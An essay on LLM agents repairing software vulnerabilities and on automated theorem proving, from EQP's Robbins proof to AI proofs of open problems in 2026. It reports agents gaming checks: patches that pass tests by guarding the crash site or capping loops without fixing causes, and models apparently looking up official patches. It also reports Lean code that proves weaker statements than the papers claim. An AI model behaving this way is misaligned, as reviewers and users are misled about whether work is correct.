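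The systems still followed GenProg's outline, but with a language model in place of the random edits. The model proposed a patch, and the system compiled it, replayed the input that had caused the crash, usually ran the project's own tests, and tried again if anything failed. In *SoK*, a study of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) also gave the 63 vulnerabilities to a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, from August 2025. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but 20 of them (38%) were wrong on manual review. The error rate for patches submitted by the top two teams was 16% to 21%. Running Claude Code cost about $120, and the manual review took a person-week.

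The errors were more sophisticated than GenProg's. When a program hung in an infinite loop, agents often capped the number of iterations without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but got the colours wrong at the edges, because each pixel's conversion depends on its neighbours. The project's tests missed this error because they didn't cover edges.

Progress since then has been quick. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by members of the winning team, repeated the exercise on the same 63 flaws with the agents available in February 2026. The best agent fixed about 45 correctly (71%), compared with 33 for Claude Code the year before. About 20% of that agent's passing patches were wrong. The team read all 630 patches by hand and found 145 wrong patches that had passed the checks. Of these, 55 changed what the program normally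 does and 38 treated the symptom without fixing the cause, with some patches counted in more than one group.

Team Atlanta also had a model choose among several agents' passing patches, using only the patches themselves. Its choices usually matched or beat the best single agent, and choosing from three candidates worked about as well as choosing from ten. So a model can do some of the reviewing that tests don't do, though all the patches it chooses from may be wrong.

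### The 1Password study

A much gloomier result came out in August 2026. The password-manager company 1Password picked six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including ones in Linux and Chrome, whose complete fixes needed changes in several places. It had two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, write 540 patches each for every vulnerability. The prompts varied, and some deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the remedy. After discarding 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch, the researchers had 6,080 to analyse. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the outcome:

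| Outcome | Share of patches |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a clean-fix rate above 67%, but it was 31% with carefully vetted guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, for example, user input could reach a component that runs whatever expression it receives. The proper fix was to replace that component with one that can't run dangerous expressions, but both models often filtered out the dangerous characters instead.

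There are several reasons to discount these figures. The cases were hard by design, and 1Password sells security products. The company has since said that its constraints on the agents, including cost limits, may have held them back. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* points out that the study left out newer models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The grading was also unreliable, and this may well have made the results look better rather than worse. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the full paper section by section, the two models graded the patches themselves and agreed with human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. They graded against the official fix, which for the Linux flaw contained a mistake that the maintainers corrected soon afterwards. The models' patches reproduced that mistake 248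 times, and the graders caught 24 of those cases. Some of the 26.0% were therefore probably not clean fixes.

The Linux study didn't measure how people would have scored, but a comparison exists for ordinary bug reports. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, found that an older open model, Llama 3.3, introduced 135 vulnerabilities while fixing issues on which human developers had introduced 12. On a smaller set of issues, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers two.

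The 1Password result is best read as a measure of hard repairs under poor conditions, so it doesn't show that current agents fail at most patches. It does show that asking a model whether a patch is right is a poor substitute for actually checking it.

### Stricter tests

Coding agents are now very good at passing checks they can run. SEC-bench contains 300 real vulnerabilities, and a patch passes if it stops the original crash. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of them. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected that this score overstated the agent's ability. About a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' original patches, which the models had probably seen in training. Many others added a guard where the program crashed, even when the fault was elsewhere in the code.

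One example comes from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler is supposed to bundle the arguments of a function call together when there are 15 or more, but a wrong constant made it miss a case. The part that runs the compiled program then treated the arguments as bundled when they weren't, and read the wrong memory. The developers corrected the constant. The agent instead added a check for a proper bundle at the point of the crash. This stopped that crash, but similar calls still crashed and others silently used the wrong arguments.

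PatchBench, published in September 2026, has 213 tasks in which the fault lies away from where the program crashes. Shen and colleagues moved old vulnerabilities into newer code and altered the code around them, so that a remembered patch would no longer work. They also made the check stricter. The patched program had to survive fuzzer-generated variants of the crashing input, pass the project's tests and give the right output on harmless inputs.

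| Agent | Original crash gone | All crash variants gone | Behaviour also correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

The fall from 97% to under 60% is less severe than what happened to GenProg. When Qi and colleagues tightened GenProg's tests, its repairs disappeared altogether, even though the system could run the new tests during its search. The 2026 agents had no access to the stricter checks while they worked and still passed them on more than half of the tasks, which were chosen so that shortcuts would fail. Opus 4.8 was also one of the two models in 1Password's study, so its 57% here suggests that much of the gap between the studies comes from the cases, the misleading prompts and the grading.

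Agents might do better still if they could run the stricter checks themselves. The AI Cyber Challenge offers some support for this, since its more accurate systems tended to replay several crashing inputs, fuzz the program again after patching it, or have a model criticise the patch. Spending more seems to achieve little on its own. Raising the spending limit fivefold hardly changed the PatchBench scores, and all 11 agents tested failed on the same 67 tasks.

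### Who supplies the right answer

Machines have thus moved from running tests to designing fixes, while the benchmark problem of making a failing program pass its tests without breaking it has stayed the same. Many of the fixes are usable on real bugs, but they are unreliable enough that someone has to read them. Anthropic advised 1Password to test patches by running them rather than inspecting them, and to keep human experts as the final reviewers for now.

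Building the check is only partly automated. In PatchBench, the fuzzers needed about 20 minutes per task to generate crash variants and harmless inputs. But Shen and colleagues needed a correctly repaired program to determine the right output for the harmless inputs, and they curated the repairs by hand for all 213 tasks. A maintainer with a new bug has no such program. Developers often add new tests along with a fix, and Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, observe that these tests can encode where the root cause lies and how best to fix it. The developer has already understood the bug by the time these tests are written, so the best tests tend to come too late to guide the repair.

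A language model can at least guess at the right answer, because it can interpret a function's name, comments and documentation, which EvoSuite could not. It could well detect that the code contradicts the shop's website, which promises free delivery at £50. The guess is least reliable where the answer depends on facts that nobody wrote down. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, had a Gemini model patch Java vulnerabilities from a single prompt, without tools. The model fixed 45% of the endless loops and none of the flaws in input validation, where the programmer has to know which inputs the application should accept.

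Sometimes people have to decide whether there is a bug at all. Qi and colleagues read the project histories behind the 105 supposed bugs used to evaluate GenProg and found that 36 were not bugs. The developers had changed what they wanted the program to do, so the old behaviour failed the new tests.

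## Automated theorem proving before language models

A formal proof is a list of statements in an artificial language, in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A simple program can check each line, and if every line passes, the last one is a theorem. A list that passes this check is by definition a formal proof, whereas a software patch can pass every test and still be wrong.

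The statement can still be wrong. Somebody has to translate the theorem into the artificial language, and a mistranslated theorem may have a valid proof. Translating the proof is also laborious, because mathematicians skip steps. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, give the example of the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. It starts by supposing that the root is a fraction in lowest terms. A formal version must also prove that any fraction can be reduced to lowest terms.

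A *proof checker* only verifies finished formal proofs. An *automatic prover* takes a statement and some axioms and searches for a proof on its own. With a *proof assistant*, such as Isabelle or Lean, a mathematician writes the proof in fairly large steps, the software fills in small ones where it can, and a checker verifies the result.

### The 1958 forecast

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". (Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, believes that Simon first made the prediction in 1956.) They had some reason for optimism, because with Cliff Shaw they had already built the Logic Theorist, which proved statements in elementary logic. It was the only working system presented at the 1956 conference where artificial intelligence got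 its name.

The ten years did produce a new theorem, though hardly in the way they had meant. Beeson recounts that in 1966 someone was guiding an interactive prover called SAM towards a known result. Along the way SAM derived an equation, and the person, not the program, noticed that it answered a related open question.

In 1965 Alan Robinson published a better method for provers, called *resolution*, a single rule of inference that replaces many others. From "it is raining or the road is dry" and "it is not raining or the match is off", resolution gives "the road is dry or the match is off". Robinson called it "machine-oriented, rather than human-oriented". A group at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois built provers on resolution and on similar rules for equations. From the late 1970s the group worked on a problem that some very good mathematicians had failed to solve.

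### The Robbins problem

Boolean algebra is the set of laws that "and", "or" and "not" obey. In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to derive all of them. Herbert Robbins then asked whether a simpler third equation would do. Robbins kept the first two, which say that neither the order nor the grouping of the terms in a sum matters. With + for "or" and n for "not", Robbins's third equation is:

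```
n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x
```

Ordinary logic satisfies all three equations. In the last one, n(x + y) is true when x and y are both false, and n(x + n(y)) is true when x is false and y is true. So one of them is true exactly when x is false, and the outer "not" turns that back into x. The hard question is whether anything that satisfies these three equations must obey every other law of Boolean algebra. It isn't even obvious that two negations cancel out. Robbins and Huntington couldn't settle the question, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski, who gave the problem to graduate students and visitors.

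Around 1980 Steve Winker looked for extra assumptions that, added to the three equations, would guarantee a Boolean algebra, and found two very weak ones. The first is that some pair of elements C and D satisfies C + D = C. The second is weaker still, requiring only that n(C + D) = n(C) for some pair. Winker proved by hand, with hints from Argonne's provers, that either assumption is enough. Anyone who could derive the existence of one such pair from Robbins's equations would therefore have solved the whole problem.

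William McCune, also at Argonne, wrote the program that did it, a prover for equations called EQP. It started with Robbins's equation and the assumption that no pair satisfied Winker's second condition, and looked for a contradiction. Its basic move was to use one equation to replace part of another with an equal expression. Each new equation could be used in further replacements, so the number of possible moves grew very quickly.

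In the Oxford lecture *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, Hurd explains how McCune limited this growth. EQP rewrote long expressions as shorter ones wherever it could, and it skipped replacements it could have made at an earlier step. It also had the first two equations built in, so it did not waste time deriving x + y from y + x. Building them in made matching harder, because two sums can match in many ways when the order of their terms doesn't matter. In one of Hurd's examples, a sum of three terms matches a sum of four in 1,044,569 ways, and a pruning rule cuts these to 139. Pruning meant that EQP could, in principle, miss a proof that existed.

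In October 1996 EQP found the contradiction after eight days of computing. According to Dean and Naibo, it had attempted about 2.6 million rewrites and generated 49,548 equations. The proof was about fifteen lines long. The job had been running in the background, and nobody noticed it had finished until a day later.

The proof in McCune's published paper uses Winker's first condition, with C = x + x and D = n(n(x + x + x) + x). In ordinary logic this D is always false, and adding "or false" to a statement changes nothing, so the pair is easy to understand once someone has written it down. The hard part was proving that it works using only Robbins's three equations.

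McCune, quoted by Marciszewski (1997) in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, explains that the solution was automatic in the sense that the user did not know the answer, but that it took more than "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He repeatedly ran the program, studied the output and adjusted the settings. Weeks of failed runs preceded the successful one. The settings controlled general matters, such as how long an equation could be and when to prefer older equations to shorter ones, and were not specific to Boolean algebra.

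EQP found the derivation, McCune designed and tuned the search, and Winker had worked out what to search for. Winker's part may have been less essential than it looks. McCune's web page for the paper, *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, also lists EQP proofs of Winker's reductions and a direct proof of Huntington's equation that EQP found in one of its searches. Still, Winker's reductions gave McCune an easier target, which must have helped while he was looking for settings that worked.

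The *New York Times* put the story on its front page, and Beeson says the proof fulfilled Simon's forecast, thirty years late. It is doubtful that the theorem was "important". Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* lists a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones. In the early 2000s Beeson estimated that computers had been the first to prove fewer than 100 theorems. McCune, quoted by Hurd, advised treating a computer as "just another colleague" that sometimes helps and frequently doesn't.

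### Human strategy and machine casework

In the best-known computer proofs, the machine had a narrower job than EQP's. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the infinitely many possible maps to a finite list of configurations, which a computer then checked one by one. Beeson gives the number as 1,476, while Dean and Naibo give more than 4,000 graphs. Either way, no referee could repeat the work by hand, and the journal's editors asked for an independently written program to confirm the result.

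Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, announced in 1998, followed the same plan. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Hales devised the strategy, and computers worked through an enormous number of cases. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct.

Proof assistants eventually removed these doubts. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research announced a formal verification of the four-colour theorem at the end of 2004, and a project led by Hales finished one for the Kepler conjecture in 2014, after about eleven years. In both cases people already had a proof and wanted certainty. Computers now checked the whole argument instead of only the cases, but people still supplied the ideas.

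Problems that consist entirely of casework suit machines better. A *SAT solver* takes a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" and determines whether any assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize in the 1980s. The question was whether every way of colouring the whole numbers red or blue must leave some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (since 3² + 4² = 5²), all one colour.

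In the translation into logic, each number gets a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple adds two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue. The solver then guesses some values and works out the consequences. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. When the consequences contradict each other, the solver goes back and changes a guess.

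The solver found a valid colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and showed that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. After simplification, the formula for 7,825 still had 3,745 variables, so the number of rows in a full table of assignments would have been 1,128 digits long. By cutting off branches early when they could not lead to a solution, the solver finished in about four years of processor time, or roughly two days on an 800-core machine.

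The resulting proof takes up 200 terabytes. A program can check it, so nobody doubts the answer, but the proof doesn't explain why 7,825 is the limit. Heule and Kullmann suspect this may be an "alien truth", with a short statement but no proof short enough for a person to understand. The result also leaves the same question open for three or more colours. Understanding why two colours fail would probably help a mathematician with three.

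### Programs that looked for interesting mathematics

People chose the questions that EQP and the SAT solvers worked on. Twenty years before EQP's success, Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had tried to automate that choice. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and 250 rules of thumb for exploring them. AM was not designed to prove anything. It kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and always chose the task with the best reasons. One rule of thumb was to loosen a condition if ten times as many things failed it as met it. AM used other rules to estimate how interesting a concept was and drop the dull ones.

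The thesis's chapter *Results* (1976) follows the best run task by task:

1. AM looked for pairs of equal objects and found very few, so it tried looser versions of equality. One of them was "same size".
2. It reduced each collection to a standard form, a row of identical marks, so that collections of the same size looked the same. The user renamed these rows "Numbers".
3. Operations on collections, restricted to these rows, gave addition and multiplication.
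4. Running multiplication backwards gave divisors. AM sorted numbers by how many divisors they had and kept returning to those with exactly two, the primes.
5. It found that every number it tried was a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number it tried was a sum of two primes. The second of these is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

This is remarkable for a program that started without the concept of a number. By Lenat's account, though, AM found no new mathematics entirely on its own. *Evaluating AM* (1976), a draft chapter, rates about half of the program's hundred or so new concepts as reasonable to explore and calls the others "real losers", such as the set of even primes. AM's rules sometimes led to better choices than Lenat would have made. He was annoyed that the program spent so long on numbers with unusually many divisors, until they turned out to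 have an interesting pattern, which Srinivasa Ramanujan had published in 1915.

The user partly guided AM in the run that Lenat printed. AM had to prompt the user for good methods of finding square roots and divisors, and the user also supplied the familiar names for its concepts. In *Discovery Systems*, a paper based on a partial reconstruction of AM, Haase (1987) objects that AM's "Numbers" were only rows of marks, and that Lenat connected them to numbers by naming them.

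AM's results got worse as it moved away from the concepts it started with. The thesis's *Overview* (1976) attributes this to reliance on hindsight. Lenat had extracted AM's rules from what mathematicians already knew to be fruitful, so they worked well on sets and whole numbers. New concepts needed new rules, and AM couldn't write them. Its interest score was an unchecked proxy for a concept's value, since only later mathematics can show whether a concept was worth having. The score therefore predicted value best where the mathematics was already familiar.

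Haase also identifies a more mechanical fault. The rule that produced numbers created concepts in a form it could not take as input, so it worked only once. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was meant to discover rules of thumb as well as concepts. Lenat and Brown concede in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this was much harder than they had expected.

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, written at the University of Houston in the 1980s, was less ambitious and more useful to mathematicians. It worked mainly on graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Graffiti stored a collection of graphs, calculated quantities for each, and proposed inequalities between these quantities that held for every graph in the collection. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points, counted in lines, is never more than the size of the largest set of points in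 which no two are joined by a line. In a chain of four points, for example, the average distance is 1.67 and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

A later version of Graffiti kept an inequality only if it gave a sharper bound than all the earlier ones on at least one stored graph. This rule removed many trivial conjectures without any theory of what mathematicians find interesting. When somebody refuted a conjecture, Fajtlowicz could add the counterexample to the collection, and later conjectures had to hold for it too. Graffiti thus had a partial check that AM's interest heuristics lacked. Mathematicians still had to decide which conjectures deserved their time and prove them.

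### Why a perfect check was not enough

The main obstacle was the number of possible proofs. If ten moves are available at each line, there are 10¹⁵ possible proofs of fifteen lines, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about 32 years to check them all. A computer ten times as fast would manage only sixteen lines in the same time. The British mathematician James Lighthill called this the "combinatorial explosion" in 1973, and said it cancelled out the benefit of faster machines.

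Theory gave little hope of avoiding long searches in general. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists. If Robbins's conjecture had been false, EQP could have searched for ever without establishing that. Such a procedure does exist for arithmetic with only addition, but it is impractical in the worst cases. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such procedure must take more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n, where c is a positive constant. Adding a fixed number of symbols squares this minimum.

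Dean and Naibo argue from results like these that finding proofs is inherently difficult and that AI will not make it substantially easier. They are right about the difficulty for arbitrary statements, but their conclusion about AI doesn't follow, because the theorems concern the worst cases and mathematicians do not choose their problems at random. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the questions people care about could be easier than average. People find proofs far longer than fifteen lines without trying every combination, so there must be ways to guide the search. AI systems trained against proof checkers have since found many of them.

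The provers of this period had very little to guide their search. A proof checker accepts or rejects a finished proof but doesn't measure progress towards one. Fuzzers had code coverage for that, and provers had nothing as good. EQP favoured short equations, which is sensible in algebra but doesn't distinguish a key step from a useless one of the same length. Mathematicians can often tell from experience with similar problems which intermediate result is worth aiming for. Nobody managed to turn that experience into rules that worked outside a small area, and AM shows how quickly such rules could stop being useful.

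### The position in 2023

Before language models, computers had reliably checked formal proofs for decades and had generated millions of formal steps. They designed whole proofs only where general-purpose search was enough, mostly in algebra problems with a few equations and in finite combinatorics. In proof assistants, they filled in small steps.

People still built nearly all of the harness by translating theorems into formal language or into formulas for a SAT solver. Some of these translations took ingenuity. Dean and Naibo mention the Keller conjecture, a question about tiling space with cubes. Researchers settled it with a SAT solver in 2020, after a much more elaborate encoding than the Pythagorean triples problem had needed.

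Programs had also begun to suggest statements to try to prove, first with Graffiti and later with machine-learning systems that looked for patterns in mathematical data. Mathematicians decided which suggestions to pursue. In 2024, Dean and Naibo wrote that they knew of no high-profile open question whose solution could reasonably be credited to a computer.

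## AI systems that prove theorems, 2024 to 2026

Developers use reinforcement learning to train the systems that overtook EQP and the other provers of its time, and a proof checker supplies the score.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, is the best-known early example. It wrote its proofs in Lean. The training went roughly as follows:

1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, in many versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements.
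2. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement. A neural network suggested possible next steps, and a search program explored the promising ones.
3. Lean checked the steps and confirmed any finished proof.
4. Training adjusted the network so that steps from successful proofs became more likely. The network also learned to estimate how many steps an unfinished proof still needed.
5. AlphaProof returned to the statements and could now prove some that had defeated it before.

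The older provers had no way to measure their progress. The estimate in the fourth step provided one, because a network trained on enough finished proofs can learn to recognise when a new proof is nearly complete.

The translations did not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem was usually still a mathematical statement, true or false, that AlphaProof could practise on just as well.

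People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into formal language by hand, because the translations had to be accurate. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with a second system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six. On the hardest problems, it generated many variants of the question and trained on those before trying the original again.

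### Open problems settled in 2026

By the end of November 2026 AI systems had settled dozens of high-profile open questions. These are some from the five weeks before that:

- **Yang–Mills theory.** An OpenAI system proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians confirmed the result in Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open.
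- **The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.** A system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved this conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, as one of the two people who posed it reports in Aaronson (2026), *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.
- **The Riemann hypothesis.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof.
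- **Linear programming.** Linear programming finds the best plan under simple numerical constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. OpenAI released an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this one of the two big open problems in optimisation.
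- **The polynomial Hirsch conjecture.** This was the other. It held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. OpenAI's system disproved it, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that mathematicians regard as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, and the next day it settled how fast large matrices can be multiplied. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the work grows as the size of the matrix to the power 9/4, so doubling the size multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools.

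This record consists of successes, and the companies have said much less about what their systems tried and failed to prove, so it shows what these systems can do but not how often they succeed. When OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, Aaronson was surprised not to find his own conjecture among them, since he assumed OpenAI had tried it.

### Who did what: the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

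Some quantum algorithms need exponentially fewer queries to their input than any ordinary program, but most of these algorithms rely on a hidden pattern in the input. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis suspected that quantum computers have no such advantage for yes-or-no questions on random inputs.

They turned this into a question about polynomials. By an earlier theorem, if a quantum computer looks at its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the input, of degree at most 2T. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits, each 0 or 1:

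```
f = 0.1 + 0.5·x4 + 0.2·x1·x2 + 0.1·x3
```

Flipping the fourth bit always changes f by 0.5, and no other bit ever changes it by more than 0.2. An ordinary computer can read only the fourth bit and narrow f to between 0.1 and 0.4, or between 0.6 and 0.9. It can imitate the quantum computer by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the others hardly affect f.

The method would fail if a polynomial could depend slightly on very many bits without depending substantially on any of them. The conjecture is that if a polynomial has a low degree, stays between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a sizeable influence on it, however many bits there are.

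So people had supplied the question, the reason to care about it and the translation into polynomials. They had also proved many special cases, and in August 2026 Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan settled the prediction for quantum algorithms that read their input in a fixed number of parallel rounds.

PSI's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of its run. The proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice. Lean accepted the final version.

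The same four theorists read the proof and released an exposition for other experts two days after the announcement. They found that the proof brought several lines of work together "in a rather magical way". Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. The system appears to have taken the central creative step, in a field that people had prepared unusually well.

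### Who did what: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula predicts that count to within 40,000. The hypothesis implies that however far one counts, the formula's error grows little faster than the square root of the range.

Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since childhood and planned to adapt a counting trick to the primes. Sergei Stepanov had used the trick in 1969 to prove an analogous statement about equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting a root where it vanishes m times as m roots. So if a polynomial of degree d vanishes m times at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most d/m solutions. The trick is hard to carry over to the primes because "vanishing m times" has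 no obvious meaning for whole numbers.

Alpöge found two ideas in a simpler setting that might get round this, and steered Claude towards the corresponding case for the primes. By his own account, he could not keep up with Claude after that. Among other things, Claude suggested applying a known operation, the theta lift, repeatedly in a chain, with each link doing the job of one more "time over". The chain grows without limit as the range of primes grows. Alpöge was not an expert in this part of the theory, and he released the proof before he had mastered it.

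Humans developed the theory. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a number theorist who told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. People had also written the formal statement. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had vetted it.

The explanation of the proof came last and is unfinished. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean without a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in classical language but does not yet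 prove any of them outright.

It is hard to say how much of the result is due to Alpöge. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) ranks him perhaps above anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of that is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. Torres also notes that Quanta contrasted Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. So expert guidance helped with this problem, but many others did not need it.

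### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a formal statement that goes wrong in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and the following line of Lean looks like a fair translation:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ" is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

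Someone would notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the translator had remembered to exclude 0 but had covered only the case n = 4. Fermat proved that case, and Lean would accept the proof. A checker cannot catch this error, because the file doesn't contain what the translator meant to state. Someone could write the intended statement in Lean for comparison, but they would then have to check that statement too.

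Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a proof in Lean. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that formal statement, or one with quietly altered definitions? Does it exploit a bug in the checker? Software can check the last three. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. The communities relied on the experts who had vetted Mathlib to ensure that its statement matched the informal one.

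Yang–Mills theory had no such ready-made statement, and the hard part was finding a theorem that would establish the claim. The theorem OpenAI offered was at first a little too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues had to formulate stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, which proof checkers don't check for either.

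Weaker statements are also common in the October release. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the code had passed Lean's check could easily think that Lean had verified the main theorem.

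A correct formal theorem also does not guarantee the written argument that goes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds, but someone who studies the written proof to learn why it is true may be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

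Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used its AI system to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no definition leaves out one of the groups, since the list would then be incomplete and the theorem false. It does not rule out a definition that includes too much, because the theorem would still be true but weaker than mathematicians thought.

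Errors of this kind can spread, because later proofs build on earlier definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems. They want a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage.

### Choosing problems, posing conjectures and building theory

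The judgment that has clearly passed from mathematicians to AI systems is the kind used inside a proof to decide which intermediate result to aim for, which theory to bring in, and when to give up on an approach. EQP had none of this judgment. Claude's chain of theta lifts is a good example of it, since no search through short equations would have found that chain.

People still chose most of the famous targets. Most of the questions on the 2026 list were decades old, and mathematicians already considered them important. Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July after Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the 10,000 AI agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, Quanta Magazine reported.

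There are a few signs of AI systems deciding for themselves which results are worth pursuing. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked an earlier version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a different result while trying, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians then worked out how the result related to earlier research. Recognizing that an unplanned result was worth publishing took some judgment, though only a little, and Anthropic chose the example, so it may not be typical.

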